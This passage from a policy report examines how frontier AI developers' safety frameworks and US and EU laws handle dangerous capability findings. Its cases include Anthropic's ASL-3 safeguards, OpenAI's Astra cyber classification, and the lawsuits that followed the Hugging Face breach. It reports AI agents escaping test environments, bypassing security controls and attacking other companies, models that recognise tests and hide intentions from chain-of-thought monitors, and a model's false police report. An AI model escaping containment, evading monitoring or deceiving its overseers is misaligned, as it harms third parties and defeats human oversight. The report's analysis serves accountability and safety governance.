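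| If safeguards are not ready | A delay is optional, except in two situations that depend on rivals | No release at High; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release until the governance function accepts the remaining risk |

OpenAI's framework has the strictest rule for a model whose safeguards are not ready. In August 2026, the company promised to revise the framework. Anthropic's framework is the clearest about who makes decisions. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's framework who would be accountable for a bad decision.

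Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind sets a deadline for adding safeguards after a worrying result. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

Outside reviewers play a small part in these decisions. Anthropic must get an external review only if a model meets the policy's definition of being able to automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for one. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments arrive after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

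### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required them for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic had ruled out this capability for every earlier model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had the capability. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

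The finding led Anthropic to adopt two kinds of safeguard. It used classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen, to block help with such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, for example by requiring a second person to approve access. More than a year later, its policy still commits it to maintaining or improving these protections.

This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does before anyone has proved a danger. But the safeguards were ready when Anthropic wanted to launch, so the case doesn't show whether the company would have delayed a finished model to wait for them.

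Anthropic had also relaxed the security standard eight days before the launch. The standard already exempted the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could expect people to doubt its motives because it changed the standard just before having to meet it.

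### The Astra finding

OpenAI's clearest case began in the first week of August 2026, when tests of an unreleased model, Astra, showed large gains in coding and hacking. On August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things without human help:

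- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal

Before Astra's classification was final, OpenAI paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

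OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that specialists testing the model had seen it find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working attacks.

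OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the final classification. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

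OpenAI limited the release's strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work by organisations looking for their own security flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

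Reaching the highest level in OpenAI's framework therefore delayed some work on the model and restricted its use, but did not keep it off the market for long. Releasing the model may have been the right decision if the safeguards work, but OpenAI's own management made that decision and had a commercial reason to favour release.

### What caused each pause

The Astra finding came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach, and their effects are easy to confuse. Astra was not involved in the breach. The table lists OpenAI's stated reasons for each pause separately.

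| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | July | The breach | A separate check of each type of work |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From August 7 | The Astra finding | Meeting the standard |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Both, together with rapid research progress | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
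| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | The same | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves well |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Stronger containment |

The second row is the best evidence of the finding's effect, because those restrictions applied to Astra in particular. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the two-week pause was due to the finding and how much to the breach. OpenAI named both in its August 18 announcement. In September, it said it had paused some frontier training, including Astra's, after the breach. Without the breach, the finding might have led to a shorter pause or none.

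In the September pause, staff stopped work because a model had done something it should not have been able to do, not because of a capability threshold.

OpenAI ended each pause on its own judgement. Its August announcement lists the work done during the two-week pause but no test the company had to pass before restarting. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But a less worried company could have restarted after two days under the same procedure.

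The people who carry out the procedure can change too. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, OpenAI still had people who could identify the danger in Astra a few weeks later.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

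A company can also change the rule itself. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally."

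Its main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer would need to make that a model is safe.

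Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has to match them.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of each other, and all but one rival have strong safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and that rival lacks a good safety case, so a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. The policy adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but this is much weaker than a promise.

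The argument about rivals is sound for one company but dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls only to about 3.9%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if all five reason this way, none of them will stop.

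The other two frameworks also allow this argument. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may count the weaker safeguards on a rival's public model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic has the best check on the argument, because its board and its trust must both approve decisions that rely heavily on it.

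Critics saw the revision as a retreat. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises an alarm. This resembles what happened at NASA, where each new level of O-ring damage looked acceptable compared with the last.

Some of the changes were improvements. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the new version to make its decisions more open and accountable. The company must now explain in its Risk Reports why a model's benefits justify its risks, and it must give the full text to at least 200 employees. An employee who disagrees will at least know what the company decided and why. A promise to pause that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure might have been worse than none, because governments and rivals could have relied on it. But the old promise gave staff something definite to hold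 the company to, and the new policy has no good substitute for it.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, including five between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its framework in about two years. OSHA's list shows why thresholds need to be open to revision. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. It does not have to give advance notice, so outsiders may have no chance to object.

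### Thresholds that depend on judgement

Even an unchanged threshold can leave much to interpretation. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, found the lower threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also described the level of assurance required from safeguards against misuse as very unclear. OpenAI chose caution when it was in doubt about Astra in August, but under the same framework, less cautious managers would have had some room to argue that flaws in a browser and an operating system were not "many."

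Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such thresholds are to define precisely. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, that pace is the yearly gain from computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If each gain is threefold, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

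In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the pace must be double both the past pace and the pace that would have occurred without AI. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year, but human researchers run short of ideas and would now achieve only threefold without AI. If AI brings progress back to ninefold, it has doubled the pace, because ninefold is two years of threefold progress, but the test is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and steady progress may not lead to one. That is a fair reason, but a company could have AI do half of its research for a time without reaching this part of the threshold.

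Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, so the company's employees have to estimate it, and their estimates determine whether the stricter rules apply to the company.

### Models that recognise tests

A threshold also works only if the tests reveal what the model can and will do. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing." A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends, or hide an ability.

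Suppose testers run 200 trials and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the model treats the trials like real work, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1.5% of the time. Now suppose the testers see the same perfect score, but the model recognised 180 of the trials as tests and behaved well in them for that reason. Only the other 20 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the limit rises to about 14%.

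Companies therefore also monitor models while they work. At OpenAI, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and more powerful automated systems then investigate anything suspicious. These systems examine the model's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

The chain of thought is becoming less dependable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and other researchers have found that it doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions there. A few weeks later, Astra's safety documentation disclosed that the model had become substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning, according to InfoQ. OpenAI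 had adopted this monitoring as one of its safeguards for Astra, so the safeguard was weaker for the model that most needed it. The checks on tool use don't depend on honest reasoning, so they matter more for such a model.

### Models that only staff use

Most safeguards in these frameworks apply when a company releases a model. Staff often use a model long before that, for research, coding or tests, and sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers would have.

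If a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks, the company must reduce the remaining risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. The company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. It must still secure the model's weights adequately at every stage.

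These rules are designed to stop human attackers. Protecting the weights prevents theft of the model, but neither that nor background checks can stop an agent from breaking out of a test on its own. Google DeepMind covers misconduct by the model separately, under misalignment. When a model becomes good enough at understanding its situation and evading oversight, the company reviews the risk before "high-risk internal deployments" and may add monitoring. But this requirement does not apply to further development, and a company could classify a hacking test of an unfinished model as development.

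OpenAI had a similar gap. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, was at the lower High level. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases. The monitoring the company has required since August closes much of the gap for models at the High level.

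Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already covered. Any model that does large-scale research without human direction meets this threshold automatically. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for dangerous behaviour by employees or models. The weakness of Risk Reports is that they may describe decisions the company made months earlier.

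Internal use can also produce the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model designed to work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to write new tests. Limited internal use is a sensible way to find such problems if the limits are in place from the first day. The pause again depended on staff noticing what a model did and deciding that it mattered, not on a capability threshold.

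### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that AI developers began making to the US government in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and looked for public evidence that each company had kept it.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measures what outsiders can verify, so a company that scored zero may still have good security but publish nothing about it. Public evidence is still important, because nobody can hold a company to a promise without some evidence of what it did.

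*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of the others could have reached 52%. The scores are low partly because AI is a young industry and the criteria come from industries that have had decades to write their rules. Some companies have since replaced the versions that were scored.

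Neither study shows how often companies that crossed a threshold added the safeguards they had promised. There have been few such cases so far, and the evidence about Opus 4 and Astra comes mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right, so it could pass even after approving a dangerous model.

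## What AI laws in force can compel

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and the European Union has had rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. All three laws require developers to disclose some of what they find, but only the EU's lets an authority order a model off the market.

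### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and comply with it
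- publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model by the day of release
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

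The legislature left the central decisions to developers, who each set their own thresholds and choose how to respond when those are crossed. If a developer then fails to do what it wrote, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes "we will not release" therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we will consider."

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework after seeing a bad result, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If tests in May showed that a model had crossed a threshold that bars release, the company could loosen the rule in June, explain the change in July and release the model in August without violating the law. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

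The duty to report incidents has a very high trigger. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it is one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
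- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the public broadcaster KQED, but it injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

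Someone could still argue that the breach met the deception test, because OpenAI's agents got around its controls and the evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased, so a near miss can easily fall outside a definition like this.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena also argue that the breach showed a need for better information-sharing requirements.

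### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The version legislators passed in June barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would have been the first to judge that risk. The amended law, which mostly follows California's, omits this ban.

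New York's RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it has the same computing threshold as SB 53, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment changed the definition of a large developer from one based on computing to one based on revenue. The revenue threshold is $500 million, and the state will set up an oversight office in its financial regulator, according to the National Law Review. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens have no right to sue under it.

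The clearest difference between New York's law and California's is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The two periods may also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor described New York's as starting when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that spends three weeks debating internally whether an event qualifies could therefore miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

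### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to secure it, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so it has to act on a dangerous finding. Neither American law requires this unless the developer has promised to act.

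The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail on how to comply with the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and decide which they will accept. They agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. They also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in limited circumstances. Signatories must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and in a disruption of critical infrastructure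 within two days.

These rules apply less clearly to models that stay inside the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 covers risks that arise from development. For models intended for release, the Code addresses this by requiring signatories to assess risks throughout development. The rules may well not cover a research model that the company never intends to release, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach.

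The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It didn't delay the Commission's enforcement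 powers.

### One finding under three laws

Suppose a large developer operates in California, New York and the EU and has signed the Code. Its framework bars it from releasing a model above its cyberattack threshold without stronger safeguards but sets no rule for internal use. In May, tests show that a new model is above the threshold, but staff keep using it. In June, one of its agents escapes from a test and breaks into another company's server, causing $3 million in damage but no injuries. The developer wants to release the model in August.

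| Step | California | New York, once in force | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show the model is above the threshold | Do nothing yet | Do nothing yet | Act: assess the risk and reduce it |
| Staff go on using the model | Disclose: summarise any risk assessment for the state, typically within three months | Disclose, as in California | Act: continue only if the risk is acceptable |
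| An agent breaks into another company | Do nothing, unless the deception test applies | Do nothing, with the same exception | Disclose: report within five days, with any corrective measures |
| The developer releases the model | Act: add the safeguards its framework promises. Disclose: publish a summary of the results | Act and disclose, as in California | Act: release only if the risk is acceptable. Disclose: send the AI Office a report |

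In the American states, the developer does not have to change anything until release, and then only because its own framework requires it. If the framework had also barred internal use above the threshold, California could have penalised the company for what it did in May.

OpenAI released Astra 28 days after concluding that the model might have critical hacking ability. A developer that sends California its summaries every three months could discover such an ability, release the model and sell it before the next summary was due. OpenAI chose to announce its finding early, but SB 53 didn't require it to tell the public anything until release.

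The entries in the EU column depend heavily on what counts as "acceptable", and the developer writes those criteria and applies them first. The Commission can disagree, but it has to learn of the problem, gather evidence and reach a decision, and by then an escaped agent may have finished what it was doing.

### Penalties and stop orders

Fines can change a company's decision only if they are large enough. In the earlier example of a 1% alarm, pausing cost the firm $2 million and carrying on cost it an expected $1 million. Suppose carrying on would also violate the firm's framework. If California were certain to impose its maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the two choices would cost the same. If the state had only a 50% chance of catching the violation, carrying on would be $500,000 cheaper.

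The EU's maximum fine is much more serious. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the 3% maximum is $600 million, so even a 1% chance of the full fine adds $6 million to the expected cost of carrying on, which is enough to make the firm pause. But the Commission may never impose a fine that large, and a company that expects leniency will discount it.

| Duty | Trigger set in advance? | Named person? | Deadline? | Outside enforcer? |
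|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report an incident | Yes, but most near misses fall below it | No, only the company | Yes, 15 days | Yes, California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act: report an incident | Yes, with the same weakness | No, only the company | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, New York's attorney general |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: respond to a capability finding | Only if the framework sets one | Only if the framework names one | Only if the framework sets one | Yes, each state's attorney general |
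| EU Act and Code: report a cyberattack by a model | Yes | No, only the company | Yes, five days | Yes, the European Commission |
| EU Act and Code: respond to a capability finding | Yes, but the developer chooses the level | Partly, because the company must assign responsibility internally | Partly, because release requires acceptable risk but mitigation has no fixed date | Yes, the European Commission |

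These laws provide an outside enforcer, which OpenAI's 30-minute rule lacks, but they let the company decide much of how it responds to a dangerous capability. A developer could make such a rule enforceable from outside by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

None of the laws would clearly have stopped OpenAI's evaluation on June 27. Nobody had been hurt, and the alert concerned a test in progress. On July 5, responders found that a shared service had been taken over. This might have counted as a serious breach under the EU Code, but the Code would then have required only a report within five days. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later.

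The US government can also use export controls to cut off access to a model. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic said on June 12, 2026, that the government had issued an export-control directive, citing national security, ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had launched both three days earlier. Export controls can therefore take effect quickly, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they would be a poor tool for stopping a domestic company from running an unsafe test.

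### Enforcement so far

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour that the company's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra protections applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous."

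Enforcement in this dispute depends heavily on how OpenAI drafted its framework. The Attorney General would have to prove what the framework meant before proving that OpenAI had violated it, so unclear wording helps the company. SB 53 has apparently not yet led to a penalty, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months.

After the Hugging Face breach, the states turned to broader powers. In a multistate letter to OpenAI on August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Fifteen states joined the demand for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania's summary wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model. The error matters legally because the model was still in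 testing, so the duties that begin at release did not yet apply.

Alabama opened its own investigation on August 24 (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California went further at the end of September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). A company can decline to answer a letter, but if it ignores a subpoena, the state can ask a court to enforce it.

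*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that by then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Some models had bypassed security controls, and others may have disrupted online services or otherwise harmed websites. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is widening an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

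### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, not SB 53. Unlike SB 53, those older laws let a judge order a company to stop a practice or remove a danger to the public.

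The complaint relies heavily on warnings. The state alleges that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies and misled the public by claiming to have strict controls and constant oversight.

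According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This suggests a recurring problem, but the incidents may not all have been attacks like the one on Hugging Face, since a loss of control could be anything from a brief, harmless breach of a test's limits to a break-in.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the cyberattack. But according to its technical report, OpenAI found the evidence itself and then contacted Hugging Face. The discrepancy doesn't excuse the missed warnings, but it matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked at the end.

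Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says it received mainly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

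Pusateri's point about other labs is accurate, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models. It may even help the state, because a problem the whole industry has identified is easier to call foreseeable. But the state still has to persuade a court that inadequate software testing is a public nuisance, a category that usually covers dangers shared by a community, such as pollution.

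### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and "must be stopped."

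Much of their evidence consists of the developers' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Anthropic's warning, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company going public has to disclose its material risks to investors, so Anthropic could not have left the subject out.

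Such statements prove that executives thought the technology was dangerous in general, but they are weaker evidence that any particular test or release was unsafe. A memo about a missing control in a named test environment would help a court much more, because a judge could order the company to add that control.

The plaintiffs face other obstacles. Since 2004, a private party suing under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry's development work when the legislature chose disclosure rules in SB 53. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove a financial loss, and an order to secure OpenAI's tests is a much smaller request than a halt to development.

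### What a written warning costs

The prospect of liability can change a company's decision before any case reaches court. In an ordinary negligence claim, an injured party has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. An internal warning is strong evidence that the company foresaw the danger. If staff also proposed a cheap precaution, the company will struggle to argue that it could have done nothing reasonable.

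California law gives companies a further reason to heed warnings, because section 3294 of its Civil Code allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a defendant acted with "conscious disregard" for others' safety. In 1981 a state appeals court upheld $3.5 million in such damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire, partly because crash tests had already shown Ford that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable. In a suit that began in June 2026, Florida's attorney general makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from inside and outside the company.

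In the earlier example, an accident would cost other people $500 million. Suppose the victims would have a 20% chance of winning that sum in court without any internal documents, so the firm's expected bill is $100 million. A written warning raises their chance to 60% and the expected bill to $300 million. If the alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the warning raises the expected cost of carrying on from $1 million to $3 million. Pausing costs $2 million, so a firm that would otherwise have carried on now pauses.

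But the firm would have been $1 million better off without the memo, because it would have carried on at an expected cost of $1 million instead of paying $2 million to pause. Society would have been $3 million worse off, facing an expected loss of $5 million. A manager who understands this may tell staff to raise concerns by phone, or may not order the test at all.

Section 3294 can make the problem worse by giving companies that want to limit their liability a reason to keep warnings away from their leaders, who are best able to act on them. A company usually owes punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a senior manager knew of the danger, approved the conduct or was personally at fault. The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring therefore created more legal risk for the company than they would have by telling a colleague.

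There is little direct evidence of how often warnings go unrecorded, since unrecorded warnings are hard to count, but chemical companies have cited liability as a reason for not sharing test results. OpenAI published a detailed chronology of its mistakes in August, and California sued over the same events in November, which may make other developers' lawyers wary of similar disclosures. Withholding information was also risky, because the state's case included an allegation that OpenAI had done so.

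Lawmakers can protect useful records without excusing negligence. California's rules of evidence already stop an injured party from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so a company can fix a fault without the repair counting as an admission. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, which removes one reason to keep them vague. Neither rule protects a memo written before an accident. Fully protecting such memos would be a mistake, because a company could then ignore them with less legal risk.

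A duty to keep records works better, because it makes a missing record a violation in itself. OSHA's documentation rule for hazard findings works this way. Under SB 53, a developer would face a penalty for an empty log if its framework promised to log every serious alert, with the decision and the reasons for it, though the state doesn't require developers to make that promise.

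## Outside investigators, assessors and employee reports

An attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety rules only after learning that it has broken them. That information might come from an investigator with legal powers, assessors the developer has let in, or employees. The chemical industry has had an independent investigator since the CSB began work in 1998. AI developers have so far dealt mainly with assessors they invited.

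### What the CSB can demand

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, the same law that required OSHA to issue a chemical safety standard. The president appoints up to five board members, and the Senate must confirm them. CSB investigators may enter a plant, inspect its equipment and compel people to testify and hand over documents. A company must notify the CSB within eight hours of an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. The CSB decides which accidents to investigate, and it publishes its conclusions whether or not the company agrees with them.

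The CSB cannot order changes. Companies may ignore its recommendations, but the law requires OSHA and EPA to respond in writing within 180 days to recommendations addressed to them, stating whether they will act and, if not, why. Neither agency has to act, and OSHA has left the recommendation to cover reactive hazards open since 2002.

Congress also barred people from using the CSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a company can help investigators understand an accident without worrying that their report will be read to a jury. Managers who fear liability still have a reason to keep warnings off paper, because victims can use the company's own documents.

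### How the CSB follows up

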